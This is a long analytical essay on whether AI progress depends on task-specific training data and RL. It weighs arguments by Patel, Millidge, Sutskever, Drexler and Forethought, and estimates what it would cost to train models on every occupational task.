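Forecasters often divide AI progress into more computing and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything that lets a model reach the same ability with less computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that algorithmic progress includes better data, so the name is a bit misleading. Millidge thinks better data accounts for a large part of it. He notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, though their designs are almost the same. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice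 questions.

Millidge likens the two models to children of equal aptitude who sit the same exam, one drilled for it since birth and the other raised in the jungle. The drilling is a good reason to distrust the first child's marks as a measure of aptitude, but it doesn't show that the child has none. In Sutskever's comparison, the student who did well after 100 hours of practice was probably more talented to begin with, but would still have been talented after 10,000. Both comparisons explain how a model could score well without being a good learner, but they don't show that a heavily trained model is a bad learner.

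Millidge also proposed training an old and a new model design on old and new data, with computing held fixed, to see which change helped more. He expected the data to help more. In 2026 Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast published a very similar experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models from scratch on different combinations of the two and tested them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

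At the largest computing budget, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computing a model needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, since adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the reductions in computing were fully independent, the two changes together should have produced a factor of about 44 (12.0 × 3.7). But the researchers' figure for the combined gain, a factor of 1.57 per year, comes to only about 15 over six years, so some of the reductions seem to have overlapped.

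The models were also tiny, trained with at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. By the researchers' formula (6 × weights × tokens), training a model such as Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text, takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 630,000 times as many. The researchers warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

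Design improvements, on the other hand, probably matter more at large scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining to innovations that help more as the amount of computing grows. Some improvements also make new things possible, which a measure of efficiency can miss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a 2019 change that made long context windows practical by reducing the memory they need.

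The kind of data matters more to Millidge's argument than the size of the models. The 2019 collection was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection came from far more of the web, and its makers used software to pick out text likely to improve a model. The newer collection is better-chosen general text. No expert wrote tasks for it, and the experiment included no artificial text and no RL. The experiment therefore supports Millidge's claim that people underrate data, but it barely tests his claim that progress depends on data made for particular tasks. If anything, a large gain from better general text suggests that models can improve a lot without such data.

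One result does suggest that "better" data may partly mean data that resembles the test, as Millidge says. Training on the Pile, a 2020s collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, gave much worse results than the older Reddit-based collection, though the researchers had to extrapolate to get their figure for the Pile. They suspect that its specialised text didn't help with the ordinary English in the benchmarks.

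Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest thing to a test of task-specific data. Removing the hacking material from the later stages of training undid only about a sixth of the gain over the previous model, which is much less than Millidge would probably have expected. But in Xi and colleagues' experiments with small models, direct practice raised scores about twelve times as much as practice at something else. Millidge's premise seems to be true of only some skills, which may be the ones furthest from what a model has already learned.

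### How much training people need

Patel wrote that people don't have to practice on every piece of software they might use. That is true, but people do train for their work. A surgeon spends years in medical school and then years operating under supervision. In his June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel himself repeats the common observation that new employees may take six months or more to become worth their pay.

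Much of the training people receive also uses material that experts made for the purpose. A mathematics textbook, for example, contains explanations, worked examples and exercises with answers, much like the material AI developers buy. Medical students have general intelligence and still need lessons made by experts, so that need can't by itself show that a learner lacks general intelligence.

The amount of material is a better argument. Suppose a child hears or reads 30,000 words a day. By the age of 15, that comes to about 164 million words. The largest K2-Horizon model read 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining alone, tens of thousands of times as much even after allowing for words that take more than one token. Sutskever grants that the teenager knows much less than a model, but thinks the teenager knows it more deeply and wouldn't make some of the mistakes that models make. (Children also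 see and touch things, which the count of words leaves out.)

People also learn from a different kind of feedback. Patel gives the example of a senior researcher who mentors junior ones by showing them code and explaining decisions. Nobody has to write a grader or arrange the lessons so that the juniors succeed at least 2 percent of the time.

People may need little training partly because their ancestors' experience shaped their brains over hundreds of millions of years, as a sort of pretraining. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but has been recognising cars since early childhood with a visual system that evolution had already prepared. Sutskever doesn't accept the explanation for mathematics and programming, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He argues that if people still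 learn them quickly and reliably, they must have a better method of learning.

This argument is strong against the idea that people evolved a separate ability for programming, but weaker against the idea that programming draws on older abilities, such as following a sequence of steps, keeping track of objects and understanding what someone else wants. Sutskever also counts language among the skills that evolution probably doesn't explain, which is more doubtful, since people have spoken for far longer than they have written code. He mentions another possibility, that neurons do more computing than researchers think.

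The same difficulty affects Patel's example of robots. A person can do useful work with an existing robot by remote control after very little training, which rules out the hardware as the main problem. Patel says the robots lack a learner like the person, so developers have to collect recordings from a thousand homes to teach them to pick up dishes and fold laundry. But the operator also has evolved eyesight and a lifetime of experience handling dishes, so the robot's lack of a good learning method may be only part of the difference.

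Models also need so much practice partly because of how RL works. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that the move from pretraining to RL cut the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas a long RL attempt may end in a single grade. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and on a task the model passes 2 percent of the time, it carries about 0.14 bits on average. A person who learned only from pass-or-fail grades would also need a great many attempts.

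So people do need training for particular jobs, but they need much less of it than models do, and much of it can be explanation. That version of the premise seems right, and it supports the conclusion that today's training methods are inefficient. It doesn't show whether a model already trained this way still learns new tasks inefficiently, and Patel's dilemma depends on that.

### Training once or learning many times

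Patel's dilemma assumes that teaching a skill in advance would be pointless for a model that could learn on the job. One reply, which he discusses, is that it would still be cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of the model learn it again for each customer. If training once costs F, and n customers would otherwise each pay c for a copy to learn the skill, training in advance is cheaper when

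F < n × c

By the earlier estimate, a large set of spreadsheet tasks would cost at most $25 million. With a million customers, this would be worth paying if learning on the job cost each of them more than $25. Nearly every office uses spreadsheets, so a developer might well train its model on them in advance even if the model could learn as fast as a person.

Patel agrees that targeted training makes sense for common tools such as browsers and terminals. But he argues that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company, which models have no reliable way to pick up. Training a model on this knowledge may be useful to only that company.

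He might also have said more about the amount of training, which is evidence that a model learns badly even though training in advance is not. If a model learned like a person and could share what it learned with its copies, one copy could learn a skill in advance by reading the manual and practising for a few weeks, then pass it on. A developer would not need 5,000 tasks with 64 attempts at each, or 320,000 in all. A banker who built one financial model a week would need more than 6,000 years to make that many attempts.

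The dilemma is also weak in calling this training "pointless", because practice could be how a model becomes able to learn on the job in the first place, much as a person has to learn to read before learning from books. Patel's June 2026 essay comes close to accepting this. He writes that RL on checkable tasks has produced a model competent enough to start gaining experience of real work, and that learning from this experience could be the next stage. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that such training is doomed if a human-like learner is close.

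### Macrophages on one laboratory's slides

Patel's best example of specific knowledge comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. She thought AI would struggle with this. The AI researcher replied that classifying images is a standard problem and that training a model to do it would be easy.

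The AI researcher was probably right, and the fixability claim holds for this task. Patel objects that training a model for it wouldn't be worth the trouble. Each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and the biologist will have some other small task next week. Suppose that labelling examples, training a model and checking it cost $5,000. If the biologist spends ten hours a year on these slides, the laboratory would do better to have the biologist keep examining them. A new technician could learn the job in an afternoon from a few examples and remarks such as "ignore the dark ones at the edge, that's the stain".

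The need to train on each task separately is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to automate jobs this way, because a job contains many small tasks. Patel says people do a hundred things a day that need judgment and context, and that these things change from day to day.

But the biologist could also give a model the technician's lesson without training it, by putting the labelled examples and remarks in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, where the model uses new information during a session without any change to its weights. Interconnects, replying to an earlier version of Patel's view, argues that continual learning as he presents it is more a systems problem than a learning problem. On this view, models need better access to a user's files and history, and better tools for choosing what to read.

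The macrophage example doesn't settle which of them is right, but it would make a good experiment. Several laboratories could give a model exactly what they give a new technician and compare the two on the next hundred slides. If the model did as well as the technician, Patel's example would be much weaker evidence, at least for lessons short enough to fit in a prompt. If the model needed a thousand labelled dots, he would have been right about how models differ from people.

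### An AI researcher as the way out

The other reply to the dilemma accepts that current models learn badly, but holds that developers need task training only until it produces a model that is very good at AI research. Millions of copies of that model could then find a better method of learning.

Patel finds this "super implausible". People have worked on the problem for most of a century, and he doubts that a system without a child's basic ability to learn could solve it. He also argues that developers don't act as if they believe in the plan, because they pay to teach models to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, a skill an AI researcher doesn't need.

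The point about slides is weak. A company can believe that automated research is close and still want to sell office software in the meantime, partly because research is expensive. A company that wasn't sure how close it was would also have good reason to pay for both.

His doubt about a researcher that can't learn like a child was more reasonable in December 2025 than it is now. GPT-6 Astra has since helped prove a new result about the gaps between prime numbers, so a model can contribute to original research whether or not it learns as a child does. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because proofs can be checked, but the results of some AI research can be checked too. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has remarked that many past improvements in pretraining data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trying different data and testing the results,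 according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's account of its data experiment.

A new method of learning may be harder to find this way. An idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and choosing which ideas are worth an expensive test takes judgment that is hard to train. So the reply is stronger than Patel acknowledged, but it still depends on something nobody has demonstrated.

It also changes what "progress toward general intelligence" means. Task training can count as progress if it helps people build general intelligence, without becoming part of it. If it leads to an AI that does research and invents a better learner, it will have been progress in this sense, even if Millidge is right that the trained models lacked the core of general intelligence.

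### Tasks that nobody can repeat a thousand times

By June 2026, Patel had explained more precisely which tasks are hard to train models for. Many people say that RL works where software can check the result. Patel adds that a task must be "grindable", meaning a developer can run thousands of attempts from the same starting point. A coding task meets both conditions, since each attempt gets an identical copy of the files. Buying something on Amazon is easy to check but harder to repeat, because Amazon would detect a thousand automated shoppers and block them, so developers have to build a copy of the site first.

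Patel used this to explain why models had improved more slowly at operating computers than at coding. He mentioned other causes, including the large amount of context that video takes up, and he expected the problem to be solved once models themselves could build good copies of websites. He saw no such solution for tasks like starting a business or fighting an election, because nobody can repeat the same one a thousand times and the result may take years. A model would have only a few such experiences to learn from, he argued, so it would have to get much more out of each one.

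The record in software fits this account. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, models will succeed about half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the tasks are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. For a 90 percent success rate, it predicts tasks that would take a person hours or days.

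Developers are betting that practice on repeatable tasks will carry over to the others. Patel gives a fair account of the bet, which is that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will learn to make plans, recover from mistakes and work on a vague problem for weeks. He has doubts because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel asks why skill at office tasks would carry over to building a company if skill at short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. Surge's small test on much longer coding projects also gives some evidence that skill at short tasks can carry over.

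### Learning within a session and keeping it

The 2026 results count most against the idea that a model needs special practice before it can do anything new. Astra worked out the rules of each hidden game in ARC-AGI-3 as it played, whether or not OpenAI had trained it on similar ones. It was learning from a small amount of experience, an ability that Millidge, Patel and Sutskever said was missing.

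Patel's June essay gives the optimists' version of this point. He loosely estimates that models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, but one training run serves billions of sessions. Users care about how well a model learns within a session, and he agrees that this has been improving with more RL. If six months of work at a company could fit in the context window, the model might learn the job without any change to its weights.

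Patel doubts that this will be enough, mainly because of memory. One version of Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes of working information for each token it reads. The same model's weights hold about 0.075 bits per token of pretraining data, so the working information takes up roughly 35 million times as much space per token. People keep a few lessons from what they see at work and forget the rest, and Patel thinks this compression helps them apply the lessons elsewhere.

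When the session ends, the model's weights are the same as before. Patel compares such a model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He had already called this lack of lasting learning a basic obstacle in June 2025, after spending over a hundred hours trying to build small tools for his podcast. Astra's games don't contradict him, because the adapter that raised Astra's score only carried information from one move to the next.

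But Patel no longer sounds sure that the obstacle will last. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. In the June essay he describes how a limited version could work by the end of 2027. A model would work with a user for a week. If the user approved of the result, the developer would train the original model to make the same predictions as the model that had done the week's work. This needs no separate grader, but the model must learn the right things during that week. Patel also discusses having models practise in simulations they build themselves. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, would probably beat a beginner after each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, because it makes up for its lack of experience with extra computing, playing dozens of imagined games for every real one.

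This makes the "core of learning" look less like a single missing part. Patel acknowledges that he once thought general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning would be enough for AGI. Models made great progress on all three, and he still found something missing. He expects to find something missing again in 2030, after further progress on continual learning. Changing his view this way may be an honest response to evidence, but it also means that nobody should be very confident about which ability is essential.

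Millidge's comparison with expert systems has held up less well than Patel's point about lasting learning. Surge's model became better at software after practising office work, whereas adding medical rules to an expert system for diagnosing infections would not have made it better at repairing engines. Patel reported in December that Millidge, too, had later considered how models might keep what they learn. In Millidge's proposal, many specialised copies of a model would do different jobs, then pass what they learned back to a shared model.

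Sutskever hasn't abandoned his view either. In the 2025 interview, he described the goal as something like a very able 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job, and said he had ideas about the missing principle that he couldn't discuss. When NVIDIA announced an investment in SSI in July 2026, he said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, he described the research as being about "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

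In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported rumours that SSI had a model that updates its weights as it reads. Sutskever said nothing. The forecaster FutureSearch notes that the releases rumoured for August and October did not happen.

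## Whether task-by-task training could cover most work anyway

A customer who wants invoices processed doesn't much care whether the model learned the job the way a person would. If developers can keep adding skills quickly enough, they might automate most work even if models learn as badly as Millidge, Patel and Sutskever think they do.

### The company as the learner

A reader replying on the forum LessWrong to Millidge's essay, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, described AI companies as repeating three steps. They look for valuable skills that their models lack, build training for those skills, and include it in the next large training run. The reader thought this might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even with models far less efficient than the human brain.

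Task-by-task training could get faster over time for two reasons. First, training on some skills may improve others. The reader noted that Claude was getting better at Pokémon without having trained on it. If each round of training reduces the practice a model needs for the next skill, the model may eventually need only a few examples, as people do. Second, AI already does some of the coding involved, so the companies are gradually automating the training. The reader suggested thinking of the resulting automated company as an AGI. It would use far more examples than a person but could still learn faster, as models did in mathematics once companies concentrated on it.

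The argument depends heavily on whether transfer grows. Suppose a developer has 19 batches of skills to train and the first costs $1 billion. Without transfer, they cost $19 billion. If the first batch makes all the later ones 10 percent cheaper and nothing improves after that, they cost $17.2 billion. But if every batch makes the next one 10 percent cheaper, the cost in billions is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 8.6

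and even an endless series of batches would cost only $10 billion. The transfer experiments don't show which case is closer to the truth, because most of them trained a model on one domain and stopped. The reader was unsure too, and wished that someone would work out what it would cost to give every major job the treatment that mathematics and coding were getting.

### Drexler's services

The idea that a whole system of development could be generally intelligent is older than today's language models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which many AI systems would each do a limited job, such as translating text or designing aircraft, and some would develop new services. Drexler argued that general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities. He wrote in his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive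 AI Services framework*, that "Automated service development is general intelligence". In his view, the program that does the work doesn't need that ability itself, so a translation program never has to learn accounting if another system can build an accounting program.

This partly answers Patel's complaint that models don't keep what they learn. Drexler pointed out that people have to learn from their own experience, but a developer can collect experience from every copy of a system. A company that makes self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and send the improvements to all its cars, so no single car has to learn anything itself.

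Drexler compared services to tiles covering a floor of possible tasks. When a new task falls in a gap, a slower system trains a service to fill it. If that fails, a still slower system does the research needed to find a new method. The first customer pays for the data and computing, and has to wait for the service. In the earlier thought experiment, a system trained on a list of 10,000 tasks couldn't catalogue a collector's 500 seashells. Drexler's system could learn to do it, but if the training took 100 practice tasks at $3,400 each for data and computing, it would cost $340,000, or $680 per shell. A person could probably start after reading the cataloguing scheme. So Drexler's system would be general in that it could eventually do almost anything, but it might be too expensive for small, unusual jobs.

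Language models have not developed quite as he pictured, since one model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. The essay *RL-as-a-Service will outcompete AGI companies (and that’s good)* still argues for specialised models, on the grounds that training on enough data for a task reliably works, whereas broad transfer is uncertain, and that a private dataset is harder to copy than a clever algorithm. It also argues that specialised models are safer.

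One reader replied that whoever owns the data can add it to a general model, which would then do the task as well as a specialised model and do everything else better. The market so far supports this reply, since nearly all of Mercor's revenue comes from the developers of foundation models. Task-by-task training is therefore mostly used to build general models now, though specialised ones may survive where they are much cheaper to run or where a company won't share its data.

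### A price for the whole list

The US Department of Labor's occupational database, O*NET, divides work into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Suppose a developer buys 100 practice tasks for each of those tasks at $1,000 apiece, a price within the usual range, and spends $2,400 on computing for each practice task, following Erdil and colleagues. The other rows of the table assume that more than 100 are needed. The last row uses 5,000, the number in the earlier spreadsheet example.

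| Practice tasks per O*NET task | Practice tasks in all | Data | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 million | $1.9 billion | $4.5 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 1,000 | 18.8 million | $19 billion | $45 billion | $64 billion |
| 5,000 | 94 million | $94 billion | $226 billion | $320 billion |

Mechanize, which hopes to automate ordinary work in this way, estimates that US workers earn about $18 trillion a year in total. Even the amount in the last row is less than 2 percent of that. The amount in the first row is about a third of what OpenAI was expected to spend on research computing in 2026.

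A hundred practice tasks for each O*NET task are probably too few. O*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers, so the first row allows 2,200 practice tasks for the whole profession. Mercor trained GLM 4.7 on 1,800 professional tasks, and the model still scored only 26.6 percent on corporate law. A stronger model would start from a higher score, but just one of the O*NET tasks for lawyers covers wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts. However, many occupations share tasks, so the developer could reuse some of the practice.

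The computing figure could be much too high. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) guessed that the computing for RL on a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000. Mercor's run cost about $280 per task, which would cut the computing in the first row to about $0.5 billion. None of these figures includes the simulated software, the developer's experiments or failed runs. The estimate also makes little sense for physical work. A nurse's job includes lifting patients and inserting needles, which a model can't practise in simulated software.

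Developers may run out of expert time before they run out of money. If experts earn $150 an hour and their pay accounts for the whole $1,000, each practice task takes nearly seven hours. The tasks in the first row would then take 12.5 million hours, which is all the work Mercor's experts could do in five quarters at their spring 2026 rate. The tasks in the second row would take them more than 12 years. Hiring more people would help, but a founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher worried about contractors secretly having language models write the tasks. Developers could have models write tasks openly if they can find a way to check the tasks.

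### Most work has no public test

The first step in targeted training is to find out what a model does badly, and most jobs have no good public test for this. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* took 29 benchmarks in which models carry out realistic work and used a language model to match their questions to O*NET tasks. It counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched, and only 924 of the 18,797 tasks, about 5 percent, met that threshold. Using estimates of how long workers spend on each task, Mercor calculated that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

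The benchmarks cover 29 of the 36 computer and mathematics occupations but only 12 of the 89 occupations for healthcare practitioners. They cover lawyers' tasks well but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, even though AI could plausibly help with both kinds of work. Mercor also found that the benchmarks were more likely to cover tasks from occupations with a larger total wage bill.

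These figures probably make coverage look worse than it is. Mercor left out benchmarks that the leading models had already mastered, and limited the number of benchmarks for each family of jobs. It sells tests and training tasks, so it benefits if people believe that many are missing. Developers may have private tests for some of the other work, but they probably don't have good ones for most of it.

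Small occupations may be automated later because there is less money in automating them. Suppose the workers in one occupation earn $500 million a year in total. With about 20 tasks per occupation, each task accounts for about $25 million of that pay. Training a model on 5,000 practice tasks would cost $17 million. If the developer could charge a tenth of the pay that the model saved, it would need about seven years to recover the cost, even if the model took over the whole task. With 1,000 practice tasks, it would need less than a year and a half. So falling costs and better transfer matter most for the many less common jobs.

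### Knowledge that belongs to one workplace

O*NET describes what lawyers do in general. A new lawyer also has to learn which clause a client always refuses, who must approve a discount and which old contracts are no longer reliable. No developer can put these details in a national list of tasks, because they differ from firm to firm. The same problem arises with the biologist's slides in Patel's macrophage example.

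If a million workplaces each needed just 100 practice tasks of their own, at $3,400 per task, the total would be $340 billion, more than the figure in the last row of the table. Much of that money would have to be spent again as clients, staff and software changed. A model that can learn a firm's habits from documents in its context window avoids this cost, but it does so through some of the on-the-job learning that task-by-task training was supposed to make unnecessary.

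Some problems also aren't covered by any single task on a list. In the discussion of RL as a service, a commenter imagined one robot trained as a plumber and another as an electrician, and neither may be able to help someone who gets an electric shock from the kitchen tap. A single model trained on both trades has a better chance, which is another reason to put the data into a general model. Another commenter, replying to the case for the self-extending company, objected that a project is more than a bundle of tasks, and expected models to manage some one- to three-year tasks by 2030, but not reliably enough to replace managers.

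A firm's records would help with all this, but many firms refuse to let AI companies train on them. Forethought acknowledges that a firm's private data may be what gives it an advantage, and that an AI trained on that data could end up working for its competitors. But it expects money and contracts to overcome most of the resistance. An AI company could pay more than the data is worth to the firm, or train a model that only the firm may use. Once one firm in a competitive industry agrees, the others will find it hard to keep refusing.

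The exclusive deal is the more convincing of the two, and companies could make such deals without giving up their advantage. But it is an awkward solution for task-by-task training, which depends on spreading the cost of a skill over many customers, because a single firm would have to pay the whole cost. Forethought avoids this problem by assuming that, by then, AI will learn from about as little data as a person needs. It also admits that managers may not trust the AI company and that employees may resist training their replacements.

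Developers can get some of this knowledge without a firm's permission. OpenAI hired former bankers, who know how banks build financial models, so it didn't need the banks to hand over their files. This works well for skills that people take from one employer to the next, but not for the contents of a particular client's contracts.

### Weak returns to more RL

A developer with all the data it wanted might still find the computing too expensive. In October 2025, Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compared two ways of improving OpenAI's early reasoning models. On AIME mathematics problems, letting a model use 100 times as much computing to answer raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Because the RL gain was about half as large, matching the first gain would take two 100-fold increases in RL computing,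 or about 10,000 times as much.

Ord argued that developers' early gains from RL added little to the total cost of training because RL started so small. If RL costs a tenth as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger not quite doubles the total. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger multiplies the total by (1 + 10) / 2, or 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL already cost as much as its pretraining. Ord thought there might be one more jump beyond GPT-5 before RL could no longer be scaled up cheaply. After that, models would improve mainly by running for longer on each question, which costs money every time someone uses them.

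Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with part of this but considers the evidence thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of its chart, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. In a separate study, a better RL method gave more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at a much smaller scale. The cost of reaching a given ability level also falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that a model can first do for $50,000 might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

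The easy gains don't seem to have ended since October 2025, at least in software. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, based on how long they take skilled people. Early in 2026 the essay *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, when RL would take up a sizable share of computing. In a November report on the skills that AI research requires, METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

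Ord's slope could still be right. Faster progress might have come from better pretraining, better practice tasks or longer thinking, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed. The progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and companies had focused their training. It did not find the same acceleration on a test without outside tools, a setup that recent RL had not focused on, though it had little earlier data for comparison.

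Ord's estimate also matters less for adding new skills than for perfecting old ones. He measured how hard it is to keep improving at mathematics. A developer that moves on to insurance claims starts with a model that is weak at the task, and early gains take less training. Weak returns would mean that a lot more training is needed to turn a model that handles most claims into one that an insurer can use without supervision.

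### Better environments and the existing trend

In the Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that replacing companies' poor RL environments with good ones was unlikely to cause the sudden jump in progress that some people expected. Companies had been improving their environments all along, and those improvements were already part of the trend. Progress looks steady from outside because it comes from many separate advances, each of which may seem like a breakthrough to the people who made it. Better environments would therefore help progress continue without making it much faster.

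He applied the same reasoning to environments built by AI. Before models can build good ones by themselves, they will help people build mediocre ones, so he expected the benefit to arrive gradually. He guessed that to build good ones alone, a model would need to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours, which might happen in about three years. By November 2026, METR estimated that the best public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, but with a success rate of 50 percent.

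Greenblatt seems to have been right that models would keep improving, but too cautious about how fast. He extrapolated that in three years they would manage half of self-contained, easily checked software tasks that take a professional a month. At the pace METR most recently estimated, they would get there in the autumn of 2027, about a year earlier than he projected. This weakens the argument that steady effort must produce a steady trend, though it doesn't show that environments caused the faster progress.

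The LessWrong writer Thane Ruthenis makes a stronger objection to the self-extending process, arguing that better data mostly means hiring skilled people to write it, which can't speed up much, and that RL works only where software can check the results. On this view the process can't accelerate on its own, because people put in each skill by hand. That was a fair description of Project Mercury, but it fits less well where models already write and check practice tasks, as in *FinEvo*, which needed only 11 human workbooks. The objection is still strong for work that only an expert can judge.

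### Carrying over the method instead of the skill

Like the optimists whom Patel doubted, Forethought expects automated AI researchers to find a better learning method first, rather than developers to train today's models on every job. Models could then learn the other jobs quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, models would have more than 300 years of experience per occupation to learn from.

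Forethought argues that a learning method invented inside a data centre could also work in a hospital or a law office, because learning methods transfer well even though trained networks transfer badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a method for training networks, produced networks that mastered each game. Researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it to learn string theory.

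These examples support part of the argument. The methods are very general, but they depend on conditions that most jobs don't meet. AlphaZero's games all have fixed rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator, so a program can play millions of games against itself. Its method transfers well between tasks with those features, but nobody can play out a lawsuit a million times. GRPO works for mathematics, code and spreadsheets, but a model learns nothing from it when every attempt fails.

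The examples also don't show that *efficient* learning transfers. AlphaZero has to learn each game from the beginning, and a Transformer trained on images needs a great many of them. Only human learning is general and also needs little data. As Forethought points out, that proves such a method is possible, but a single case is little evidence of how hard the method is to find. Forethought is unsure whether training language models from scratch will ever become as efficient as human learning, and places some hope in learning from context and in artificial data.

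Results from small experiments may also fail to carry over to large models. According to MIT FutureTech, most past efficiency gains came from innovations that help more at larger scale. If the important methods only show their value in very large training runs, automated researchers will need enormous computing power to find them. Forethought agrees that this could block a rapid acceleration, but classes the problem as a shortage of computing, not data.

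Forethought proposes a sensible test in which developers create a learning method using mathematics and coding, then see how quickly it learns World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and old government computer systems. They could vary the amount of practice and compare the results with people's. If the method needed little practice in all three, we could reasonably expect it to work in many offices too. No one has published such a result yet.

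The plan still begins with task-by-task training, but for one occupation instead of 923. Suppose AI research consists of 20 tasks and each needs 5,000 practice tasks. At $3,400 per practice task, the total is $340 million, about a thousandth of the figure in the last row of the table. This is a good reason for developers to try research first. But Forethought says that RL still generalises only to a limited extent, so developers may have to build practice tasks for most parts of the work. These parts include choosing good ideas, for which there is little data and no dependable grader.

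The automated researchers might also get worse at their job as they invent new methods. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote. A method invented last week would have none of these, and a model that learns slowly wouldn't learn it well from one paper. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because AI could write the missing examples itself, though that would take computing power that today's researchers don't need.

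## Whether trained skills add up to autonomy

An automated AI researcher would have to work on a vague question for months and recognise when an idea had failed. This requires autonomy, the ability to pursue an open-ended goal over a long time without help. An autonomous worker chooses its own subtasks, notices its errors and learns from experience as it works.

Autonomy and general intelligence don't always go together. A fox can feed itself and raise cubs without help, and it can learn which farms keep dogs, but it can't learn bookkeeping. A consultant who could answer hard questions in any field but forgot each day's work overnight would be highly intelligent, but nobody would put them in charge of building a bridge. So even if targeted training made models more generally intelligent, they might still need people to run their projects.

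### More than a bundle of tasks

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, has argued that a project is more than a set of tasks. Suppose a chain of dental clinics wants a new booking system. A model may be able to design a database, build a calendar page and write the reminder messages. In the third week, someone discovers that two clinics share a dentist and that the database from the first week can't represent this. Someone has to decide whether to rebuild the database or work around the problem. Nobody could have listed that decision at the start, and it is hard to make well without knowing why the database was designed that way.

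METR makes a similar distinction when deciding what counts as a long task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

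One reply is that developers can train models on whole projects. If the task is to build an entire booking system and the grader checks the finished product, RL reinforces whatever planning and checking led to success, so developers don't have to list those skills in advance. Models can already complete some very large projects. An Anthropic engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. The model directed more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced one that starts up on a laptop, according to *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

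Training on projects that take days would be slow, because RL improves a model in rounds and each round has to wait for its attempts to finish. If one attempt takes eight days, 100 rounds take 800 days, however many computers the developer has. Overlapping the rounds would help somewhat, but developers will probably train mostly on projects that take hours and rely on the skills transferring to longer ones. In Surge's coding experiment, practice on shorter tasks helped with much longer projects, which suggests that some transfer happens.

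### The arithmetic of reliability

If a project has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the project, the chance of success is pⁿ. This makes long projects very sensitive to small differences in reliability.

| Success on each step | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
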